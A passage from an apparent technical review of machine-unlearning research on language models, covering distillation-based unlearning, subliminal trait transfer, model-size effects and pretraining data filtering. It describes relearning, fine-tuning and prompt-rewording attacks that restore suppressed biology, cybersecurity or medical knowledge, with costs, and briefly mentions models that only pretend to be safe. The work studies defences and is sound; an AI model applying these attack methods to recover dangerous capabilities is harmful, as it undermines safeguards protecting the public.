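$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

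where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise new networks, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. At $\alpha=0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a new network. Distillation then repairs the damage.

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2. A noise value of 0.2 adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.012, so the new weight is 0.212.

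Most of the change in this example is shrinkage, which is easy to reverse, as in Stone and Jupp's networks. Dividing 0.212 by 0.4 gives 0.53, close to the original weight. The damage step therefore leaves much of the information in place, and removing it depends on what the repair overwrites.

Shrinkage can still slow an attacker. In the two-weight network, shrinking (1, 0) by 60% gives (0.4, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step of relearning from there raises the output to 0.08. The same step raises it to 0.5 from (1, 0) and to about 0.02 from the fresh student at (0.1, 0.1).

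In a sweep over both settings, $\alpha$ mattered far more than $\beta$. Adding noise helped when $\alpha$ was only 0.1, but at most other values of $\alpha$ the scale of the noise made little difference, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

### The price of robustness

For the main comparison, the researchers started from the MaxEnt models, fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped distillation when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. With $P$ for performance on the forget set after relearning, they measured robustness as

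$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

The score is 0 for a model no better than its teacher and 1 for one that matches the oracle, a model trained on perfectly filtered data. If an attack brought the teacher to 80% accuracy, the oracle to 50% and the UNDO model to 62%, the score would be (80 − 62)/(80 − 50), or 0.6.

Damaging the weights more made the unlearning more robust but required more repair. For Korean, robustness increased roughly linearly with compute, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, useful gains began at about $\alpha=0.55$. At $\alpha=0.6$, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic.

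The strongest setting matched the oracle's robustness with 60 to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering would require a decision about every document.

The saving in compute may be smaller than it looks, because the 60 to 80% figure refers to training steps. A distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation of an ordinary step if the two models are the same size. The arithmetic experiments used equal batch sizes for pretraining and distillation, so 60 to 80% of the steps would take 80 to 107% of the computation.

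The student also matches the oracle only in robustness, not in general quality. The arithmetic teacher had already fallen from 87.5% to about 80% on addition and subtraction, and the stopping rule let the student finish another 5% below that, at roughly 76%.

Still, UNDO did better in these two settings than alternatives that need less compute. Lee and colleagues compared it with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU, and with methods designed to resist relearning, including SAM and RepNoise. After 500 steps of relearning, the other methods had lost much of their protection. UNDO at $\alpha=0.6$ stayed better protected for a given level of retained ability.

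### A test on Gemma-2-2B

The advantage was less clear on a model that Lee and colleagues had not pretrained themselves. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. They used RMU and MaxEnt teachers, shrank the weights by 25% and added no noise.

UNDO made both kinds of teacher more resistant to relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between general ability and resistance. None of them clearly beat UNDO on biology, while UNDO was only competitive with them on cybersecurity.

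More damage would probably have given more resistance, but the researchers could not repair it.

| Shrinkage ($\alpha$) | MMLU accuracy after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

At $\alpha=0.6$, the repaired model did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data used in the repair, which was 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma-2-2B. They expect developers with the full corpus and more compute to do better. This expectation is reasonable, since the small models needed 20 to 35% of their corpus to recover from the same amount of damage, but it remains a prediction. The Gemma experiment also had no oracle for comparison, so it could not show how far the 25% setting was from removal.

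The experiment showed why a defence needs to be tested against several kinds of attack. Some attackers shrank all the weights by 5% before fine-tuning. RepNoise, which held up better against other attacks, was much more vulnerable to this one.

### Self-distillation that keeps the original weights

Several other unlearning methods use distillation and change what the student is trained to copy, but their student starts from the original model's intact weights and so keeps what the model learned in pretraining.

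Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed *UNDIAL* as a more stable alternative to gradient ascent and NPO. It lowers the score of the memorised token at every position in the forget text, then trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only some positions, by default the half where the model gives the memorised token the lowest probability. These positions tend to hold names and dates, while the rest hold ordinary grammar that the model should keep.

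At each selected position, SHRED makes the training target by removing the memorised token from the original model's prediction and rescaling the other probabilities. If the original model gives "Paris" 70%, "Lyon" 20% and "Rome" 10%, the target is 67% for "Lyon" and 33% for "Rome". At the other positions, the target is the original model's unchanged prediction, so the method needs no retain set.

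*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the original model as the teacher, with an instruction to respond as if it had never known about Harry Potter. The student learns to make similar predictions without the instruction. On 500 questions about the books, this training cut word overlap with the correct answers from 40% to 6%, using only 1,319 tokens of questions as forget data.

The researchers then prompted each model to ignore its earlier instructions. Overlap rose from 5% to 38% for the prompted teacher, but only from 6% to 7% for the student. With DUET, the behaviour therefore no longer depended on a removable prompt, which is useful if users can only send queries. The test does not show what knowledge fine-tuning would restore.

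*SHRED* does include a relearning test with an oracle. The researchers retrained each model on 40 TOFU examples for 200 steps and measured the average probability of the forgotten answers. It rose by 0.05 for the oracle, 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. SHRED's rise was much smaller than those of the older methods, but still three times the oracle's. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, which seems to make them easier to remove.

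*Divergence Decoding* (2026) belongs in the same group. It uses two small auxiliary models to correct the main model's predictions as it runs, and can then train the main model to reproduce the corrected predictions without their help.

The targets in UNDIAL, SHRED and DUET only approximate an oracle's predictions. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that even training on a real oracle's predictions is not enough to remove the knowledge when the student keeps the original weights.

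### Whether hidden traits need shared starting weights

In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee connects the benefit of fresh weights to *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect after giving a teacher model a preference for an animal, having it generate sequences of numbers, and removing any explicit reference to the animal. In their experiments, a student model trained on the numbers acquired the preference too, but not when its initial weights differed from the teacher's.

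A short calculation shows why shared weights would matter. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output on some piece of text. The outputs then differ by about $g\cdot\Delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by $\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$. The component of this step along $\Delta$ is proportional to

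$$\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g\cdot\Delta=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge 0.$$

For example, if $\Delta=(1,2)$ and $g=(3,1)$, then $g\cdot\Delta=5$ and the step is $5\eta\,(3,1)$, which points partly toward the teacher's weights. The step points this way whatever the text is about. A student with unrelated weights would have a different gradient, and its step could point toward or away from the teacher's weights.

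The calculation raises a concern about UNDO, because its student is a shrunken copy of the teacher. When the shrinkage is slight and no noise is added, $\Delta$ is $\alpha$ times the teacher's weights. Repairing the student on any text would then tend to pull it back toward those weights, including the parts that hold suppressed knowledge. The approximation fails for large changes, but it fits the finding that lightly damaged students were the least robust.

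Researchers now disagree about how strictly the teacher and student need to share an initialisation. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that shared initialisation was necessary in a controlled setting, where the student matched only the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to the task. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between language models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

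The first set of experiments used the number-sequence design with small Pythia models. A student counted as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The gain in the last column compares each successful student with its own control.

| Teacher and student | Successful students (%) | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
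| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |

Shared weights were therefore not necessary, but they made a large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

The second set is closer to Unlearn-and-Distill because the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In the main comparison of small models, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

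Much of that transfer came from the student copying a visible trace in the teacher's predictions. Even on text that didn't mention animals, the teacher gave slightly more probability to words such as "bear". When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. In unlearning, a poor teacher would leak knowledge to its student in the same way.

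*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests an explanation that could reconcile the findings, which is that the teacher and student need similar internal structures for training on the teacher's shifted outputs to give the student the trait that caused the shift. A shared initialisation guarantees some similarity, but two models might also develop similar structures by training on similar text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent within one model family tree, but is possible across models when the queries cover a broad range of subjects.

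The new evidence doesn't overturn the Unlearn-and-Distill results. The teacher in the subliminal learning experiments displayed its preference, whereas an unlearned teacher's capability has been suppressed. A preference for bears is also much simpler than knowledge of Korean, and Lee and colleagues directly measured how slowly their students relearned Korean. But the evidence does weaken the claim that fresh weights block every hidden trait. Lee's hope that distillation might also turn a model that only pretends to be safe into one that is safe relied partly on that claim.

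Tang and colleagues also found that students taken from checkpoints in the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference from teachers taken from later checkpoints. A new network may therefore be hard to influence at first, but it would not stay that way through a full distillation run. The developer still needs a teacher whose answers and probabilities both reveal little.

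### Unlearning or cheaper retraining

Unlearn-and-Distill is hard to call post-hoc unlearning. The student starts from random weights and trains for as many updates as the original model, using the teacher's predictions in place of a data filter. This fits Lee's view that distillation works because it lets the developer rebuild the network.

Someone who expects unlearning methods to improve can instead cite UNDO as support. It starts from the existing model, and repairing a moderate amount of damage took well under half of the pretraining corpus. It damages every weight in the same way, even those unrelated to Korean, so targeting the relevant weights might leave less to repair. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, one epoch of retraining after adding random noise provided most of the protection.

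The relationship between compute and robustness supports Lee's view, at least for language. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, as we would expect if removing a capability means rebuilding structure that the whole language model shares. If a small amount of compute could remove most of the capability, robustness should have risen steeply at first and then levelled off. The curve for arithmetic was steeper at the start, so the compute needed may depend on how much structure the capability shares with the rest of the model.

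The distinction matters less to a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. That developer has to train the student and generate the teacher's predictions anyway, so the method mainly adds a short unlearning run and a check that the teacher doesn't leak the unlearned knowledge. Lee and colleagues recommend using their method when distillation is already planned. Only the student benefits, however, so the developer would still have to protect the original model's weights.

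## How model size changes the outcome

Lee and colleagues may have failed to repair a heavily damaged Gemma-2-2B because they had too little data rather than because of the model's size. Researchers who varied model size have reported opposite trends, largely because they measured different things.

### What extra weights could do

A model with more weights than it needs for the retained facts can keep traces of a deleted one. In the earlier network with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, keeping one fact required only that $w_a+w_b=2$. The original weights (3, −1) satisfy this, and so do the weights (1, 1) of a network that never saw the deleted fact, so training on the retained fact does not push the weights from one pair to the other. If the network had to keep two independent facts, only one pair of weights would fit both, and training on them would remove whatever the deleted fact had contributed.

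*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) explains that when a model has enough weights to fit its data in many ways, a solution that looks valid on the retained data can still leak information about the forget set. Language models usually pretrain on far more tokens than they have weights, but the retain sets used in unlearning are small, so the problem could well apply to unlearning in language models.

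Extra weights could also reduce the overlap between updates for different facts. If the updates for two facts pointed in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, their cosine similarity would typically be about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Deleting one fact would then barely affect the other. But Sondej's comparison of gradients for different capitals showed that real updates are far from random.

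Larger models seem to separate knowledge better if pretraining encourages it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserves some weights for an unwanted subject and steers what the model learns from labelled text into them. Some unwanted text goes unlabelled, and its influence can leak into the other weights. In one test, the model learned only as much about the subject from 144 million unlabelled tokens as a standard model would learn from 965,000. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A developer trying to remove knowledge from an ordinary pretrained model has no such reserved weights.

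### Larger models stop answering more easily

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to make three GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages from their pretraining text. They stopped training each model when it could predict and reproduce the passages no better than text it had never seen. The larger models needed fewer epochs, even though they had memorised the passages more thoroughly: the average was 17.2 for the model with 125 million parameters, 13.8 for the one with 1.3 billion, and 10.8 for the one with 2.7 billion. The smallest model's score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6, while the largest model's fell only from 11.5 to 11.1.

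Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners" because these models stopped reproducing passages word for word more quickly. That result shows suppression, and they did not test whether the models could easily relearn the passages. Models of every size also lost a lot of general ability when the researchers tried to remove 128 passages at once.

Other researchers have also found that larger models better preserve retained abilities. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that process both images and text. As the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data, the smaller model lost much more of what it should have kept. The paper's explanation is that redundant parameters limit the damage from unlearning. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) likewise reports benefits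 for larger classifiers, judged by their performance. But redundancy might also protect the knowledge a developer wants to delete.

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) suggests that model size changes the outcome of unlearning. The researchers trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. The training data also included questions and answers about half of these people, which taught the models to answer questions about the other half. The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. Afterwards they tested the same facts both by asking the question and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete.

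Under gradient ascent, the larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but completed more of the biographies correctly than the smaller models did. The gap between the two tests widened with model size, and the trend was similar for SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Every model whose training curve appears in the paper had learned the biographies almost perfectly, so a difference in starting knowledge probably does not explain the result.

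A model that can still complete the biography still has the fact, and the completion shows this without further fine-tuning. The result also suggests that the two expectations about size are compatible. If a larger model separates answering questions from completing biographies, unlearning can stop it from answering the questions with little effect on its ability to complete the biographies. Better separation would then make suppression narrower without making removal any easier.

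The models in this comparison were tiny. Krishnan and colleagues also tested OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on real facts, but only to study how a fact's frequency in pretraining affects unlearning. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn, as they had been for the invented people. Because this part of the study used only one model size, it can't show how size affects unlearning.

### Fine-tuning cost from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

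*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared relearning across model sizes. It tested four ways to produce models without medical knowledge, at six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One was to pretrain on unfiltered text and then apply RMU. The other three used a classifier to filter the pretraining data. Document filtering drops whole medical documents. Loss masking keeps medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens in the input with a placeholder.

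The researchers then fine-tuned every model on medical articles from PubMed until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that reached this level in the fewest steps. The filtered models serve as oracles, though only approximate ones because some medical text got past the classifier.

Restoring the knowledge took less fine-tuning, as a proportion of pretraining, in larger models. This was true for every method, but the proportion fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore a document-filtered model as an RMU model, 3 times as many with loss masking, and 13 times as many with token removal. The RMU model started with by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model, but most of this apparent advantage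 disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

The proportion can fall even if the attacker needs just as many tokens, because larger models are usually pretrained on more data. Under the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the smallest model would be pretrained on roughly 1.2 billion tokens and the largest on 36 billion. An attack of 10 million tokens is then 0.8% of pretraining for the smallest and 0.03% for the largest. Larger models may also learn any new subject from fewer examples. Comparing RMU with filtered models of the same size, which had learned much less medicine in the first place, largely avoids both problems. RMU did worse relative to filtering as models grew.

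The way Rathi and Radford applied RMU may explain part of the trend. They used the same settings at every size, including the learning rate, the length of the random target vector and 1,000 training steps. RMU edits only three layers, which is 43% of the smallest model's seven layers but 9% of the largest model's 32. If the batch size they give counts tokens, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each run used about 8 million tokens, or roughly 0.7% of pretraining for the smallest model and 0.02% for the largest. Longer runs would probably not have helped, because the forget loss levelled off well before the end. But an edit that covered more layers, or used settings chosen for each size, might have held up better. *DETER*, which selected the most resistant RMU settings separately for each size, found no trend with size.

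### A size effect that changes direction

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether rewording a question could bring back facts that four models had learned in pretraining and then been trained to unlearn. They used two unlearning methods. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations, and GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. They asked each question directly and then with an appeal to authority, such as "As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm…" The table shows the percentage of answers in which the model recalled the fact, first for the direct question and then for the reworded one.

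| Subject and method | OPT 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B | Reported correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, WHP | 7.0 → 13.7 | 11.7 → 12.7 | 25.3 → 37.0 | 23.7 → 18.3 | −0.92 |
| Harry Potter, GA+KL | 4.3 → 20.7 | 9.0 → 25.3 | 16.0 → 33.0 | 16.0 → 31.7 | −0.96 |
| US senators, WHP | 6.0 → 5.7 | 6.0 → 8.3 | 38.0 → 43.0 | 30.3 → 48.7 | +0.87 |
| US senators, GA+KL | 4.7 → 9.7 | 6.0 → 19.3 | 20.0 → 34.0 | 19.7 → 36.3 | −0.12 |

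The correlations use relative recovery, the gain from rewording divided by recall on the direct question. By this measure, larger models recovered less about Harry Potter under both methods. For the senators, they recovered more under WHP, but there was almost no trend under GA+KL. The trend therefore reversed between the fictional and the real subject only under WHP.

Even that reversal is weak evidence. With four models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.95 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and only one of the four correlations does. That one comes mostly from dividing the gain by the model's recall on direct questions. Under GA+KL, rewording the Harry Potter questions raised recall by 16 to 17 percentage points in every model, so the relative gain fell with size only because the larger models already recalled more when asked directly. For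 senators under GA+KL, the relative gain was flat across model sizes, but the gain in percentage points rose from 5 in the smallest model to almost 17 in the largest.

The four models also differ in more than size. Llama 3.1 8B is newer than Llama 2 13B, and it recalled at least as many facts on direct questions in every row of the table. But after the same kind of unlearning, the two largest models recalled more facts than the two smallest, however the researchers asked. The larger models may have stored more facts to begin with.

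### Forgetting inserted facts and pretrained facts

Two studies from 2026 used the Qwen2.5 family, which makes size easier to isolate, and reached different conclusions about how much larger models forget.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, fine-tuned models with up to seven billion parameters on TOFU's invented authors, then made the models unlearn some of those authors. Before unlearning, word overlap with the correct answers grew in proportion to $N^{0.269}$ for the original questions and $N^{0.111}$ for paraphrases, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore score about 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the paraphrases. After unlearning, each score was similar across model sizes, while the larger models kept more of their other abilities.

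Part of this similarity may come from the stopping rule in Margin Self-Correction (MASC), which ends training once, at enough positions, the tokens to be forgotten no longer dominate the model's most likely alternatives. Models of different sizes therefore stop at a similar level of suppression. SimNPO has no such rule but gave a similar pattern, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. MASC also freezes the model's existing weights and trains only a small adapter. Detaching the adapter would restore every forgotten fact, so equal scores cannot mean that the same amount of knowledge was removed from each model.

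Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to make models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters unlearn facts about famous people from pretraining. Their method, PURGE, has the model write several answers to each question and rewards those that avoid a list of forbidden words. More of the knowledge remained in the larger models afterwards, and they concluded that unlearning is harder in larger models.

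That conclusion depends on the scores from before unlearning, which the paper does not discuss for each size. Suppose a small model drops from 30% to 24% and a large one from 50% to 40%. The large model still scores higher, although both lost a fifth of their original accuracy. Starting scores matter here because PURGE removes fairly little knowledge. In the main experiment, which used a different model, it lowered accuracy on direct questions only from 52% to 42%, so the score after unlearning mostly reflected what the model had learned before.

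The source of the knowledge could also explain why the two studies disagree. Deeb and Roger found that facts inserted by fine-tuning were easier to unlearn robustly than facts from pretraining, and that difference may grow with model size. Nobody has tested this by applying one method to both kinds of fact at several model sizes.

| Study | Sizes compared | Source of the knowledge | What the test measured | Result for larger models |
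|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 125M to 2.7B | Pretraining | Word-for-word recall | Forget in fewer epochs, with less damage |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Up to 7B | Fine-tuning | Original and paraphrased questions | Forget about as much, with less damage |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | 0.5B to 3B | Pretraining | Questions about the facts | Know more afterwards |
| Shah and colleagues | 2.7B to 13B | Pretraining | Gain from rewording the question | No consistent trend |
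| Krishnan and colleagues | 20M to 210M | Pretraining on invented biographies | The same facts in another format | Keep more |
| Rathi and Radford | 61M to 1.8B | Pretraining | Fine-tuning needed to restore the subject | Fall further behind filtered models |

### Which prediction the results favour

Size helps most clearly in the tests that are worst at distinguishing suppression from removal. Larger models stop giving an answer with less damage to their other abilities. But when researchers looked for the same knowledge in another format, or measured how much fine-tuning would restore it, larger models did worse. According to the table of predictions, if low-compute edits can only suppress knowledge, they should do no better on larger models and may do worse. The evidence modestly favours that prediction.

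Rathi and Radford's result is the strongest evidence of the six because it is the only one to compare relearning against models that had learned much less of the subject. But it covers only one unlearning method and one subject. RMU's decline with size may be partly due to using the same settings at every size. The lack of a trend in *DETER* fits the prediction as well as a decline would.

The results are weak evidence against the opposing view that a better objective could remove knowledge. If that view is right, an objective that works on small models should also work on large ones. RMU and gradient ascent do not remove pretrained knowledge even from small models, so their failures on larger models cannot test this. RepSelect would be a fairer test, but Sondej's three models came from different families, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

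The largest model in these comparisons has 13 billion parameters, and the largest in a relearning comparison has 1.8 billion, far fewer than frontier models have. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* found that most unlearning experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It would be risky to assume that Rathi and Radford's trend holds for frontier models, for filtering as well as for RMU. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few in its prompt. Filtering would then be less effective, which could narrow the gap between it and RMU.

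## What the dispute means for filtering pretraining data

If low-compute edits can only suppress what a model has learned, a developer who plans to release the weights has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and the standard way to do this is to filter the training data. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, so the pretraining corpus is the natural place to filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

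Someone can still teach a capability to a model whose pretraining data was filtered to exclude it. Filtering protects an open-weight model only if teaching the capability takes much longer than restoring it after fine-tuning has removed or suppressed it, and researchers can measure whether it does.

Filtering could be the best option today even if Lee is wrong about unlearning in general. A perfectly filtered model is an oracle model, so an unlearning method that really removed the knowledge would produce a model that matches it. Current methods don't, which is reason enough to filter for now, but we can infer little from their failure about methods that nobody has invented yet.

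### Filtering whole documents

*Deep Ignorance* reports on several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on the full corpus, and others on a version without text about dual-use biology.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the biology papers released with WMDP. About 92% of pretraining documents pass at this stage because they contain fewer than two of the terms. A classifier then reads the rest and decides whether they concern the dangerous subject. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

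Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so the researchers changed the test to better measure what the models knew about biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

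The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences had.

An attack of this length costs only about $50 in computation, according to an estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats that as the cost of undoing the filter, although *Deep Ignorance* reports only that the models resisted attacks up to that length. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that the data would be harder to obtain than the computation. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous text would be harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless proxies.

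### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to either discard a whole page because of one unwanted paragraph or keep the paragraph because the rest of the page is useful. Even small amounts of leftover text can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens.

To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out about 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also counted neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the label covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller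 classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

Rathi and Radford calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about one thirtieth of the filtered model's computation to match document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth to match token removal. Under the usual training rule, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with $1.8\text{ billion}/\sqrt{7000}\approx 22$ million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the token-removal figure probably relies on extending the trend below the sizes they measured.

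This 7,000-fold gap was measured before any fine-tuning. An attacker does not have to close it, because the filtered model already knows English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, all of which make medicine easier to learn. In the fine-tuning attacks, the filtered model's advantage over RMU was only 13-fold.

A filtered model must also be able to recognise the removed subject, or it can't be trained to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

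Labelling errors were a bigger problem. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that looks remotely medical, but this also removes useful text. Larger models were harmed less by that loss, but the more aggressive filters still made every model somewhat worse overall.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

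Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the model learn the unwanted subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards. Selective gradient masking, the version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserves a few weights in every layer and treats the training text in three ways:

1. Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole network, but only the reserved weights change.
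2. Text labelled as safe runs through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to manage without them.
3. Text with an uncertain label trains all the weights as usual.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The method can work even when some labels are missing, because once the reserved weights have learned a subject from labelled text, the ordinary weights learn less about it from unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Suppose a prediction is the sum of one reserved weight and one ordinary weight, and the right value is 1. Labelled text has already raised the reserved weight to 0.9, while the ordinary weight is still 0. When the model trains on an unlabelled document on the same subject, the error is 0.1 instead of 1, so the ordinary weight receives a tenth of the update it otherwise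 would.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's activations. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that position. In another, they tried to remove stories about forests from a small model trained on children's stories. Filtering was the most robust method when every forest story had a label. Routing did better when some labels were missing, but it worsened performance on the other stories.

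*Beyond Data Filtering* applied gradient masking to biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer. An attacker needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to bring the model's performance on biology back to normal. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps, and one trained with only the biology articles removed took 325. The RMU model took only 50.

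At the same level of general knowledge, the masked model also had less biology knowledge than either filtered model. Masking took about 5 to 6% more computation to reach a given level of general performance. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models with up to five billion parameters. There, the method closely matched filtering and produced several versions with different capabilities from a single training run.

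Setting a few of a trained network's weights to zero takes very little compute, and here it seems to remove most of the knowledge. This shows that the difficulty of removing knowledge comes from how ordinary pretraining arranges it, and that a developer can change that arrangement. The result is consistent with Lee, who allows for an exception if a model is sparse enough to take apart.

### Gradient ascent at a different time

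Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject, and some researchers have tried to make the subject harder to learn than ignorance alone would make it. *Deep Ignorance* tested adding false biology documents to the last phase of training and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the models learned from them to exploit patterns in the test.

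*DETER*, published in November 2026, had much more success with gradient ascent, the crudest unlearning objective. To target medical knowledge, the researchers used a classifier to rank the documents in the corpus by how medical they were, then removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They pretrained the model on the remaining text, adding one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. At one billion parameters, this added roughly 1,250 steps and increased computation by about 2%.

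The table shows each model's tamper resistance, measured as the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that it needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The RMU models had the same filtering before RMU was applied.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
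| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, while RMU required about 1.5 times as much. General performance barely declined.

The researchers also ran gradient ascent after pretraining, on the filtered model with 521 million parameters. They used the same loss and documents, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. Gradient ascent after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed by about 5%, whereas ascent steps during pretraining multiplied it by 13.5.

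So the loss function cannot be the whole reason gradient ascent fails as an unlearning method. Its best-known flaw is that it keeps raising the loss until the model breaks, but during pretraining, 50 ordinary steps follow each ascent step and can repair the damage. The researchers compared six other losses on the smallest model, including one that stops lowering a token's probability once it falls below chance, and plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance. This fits Lee's view that the problem is making a change that takes little compute to a finished network, and it counts against expecting a better loss to solve the problem.

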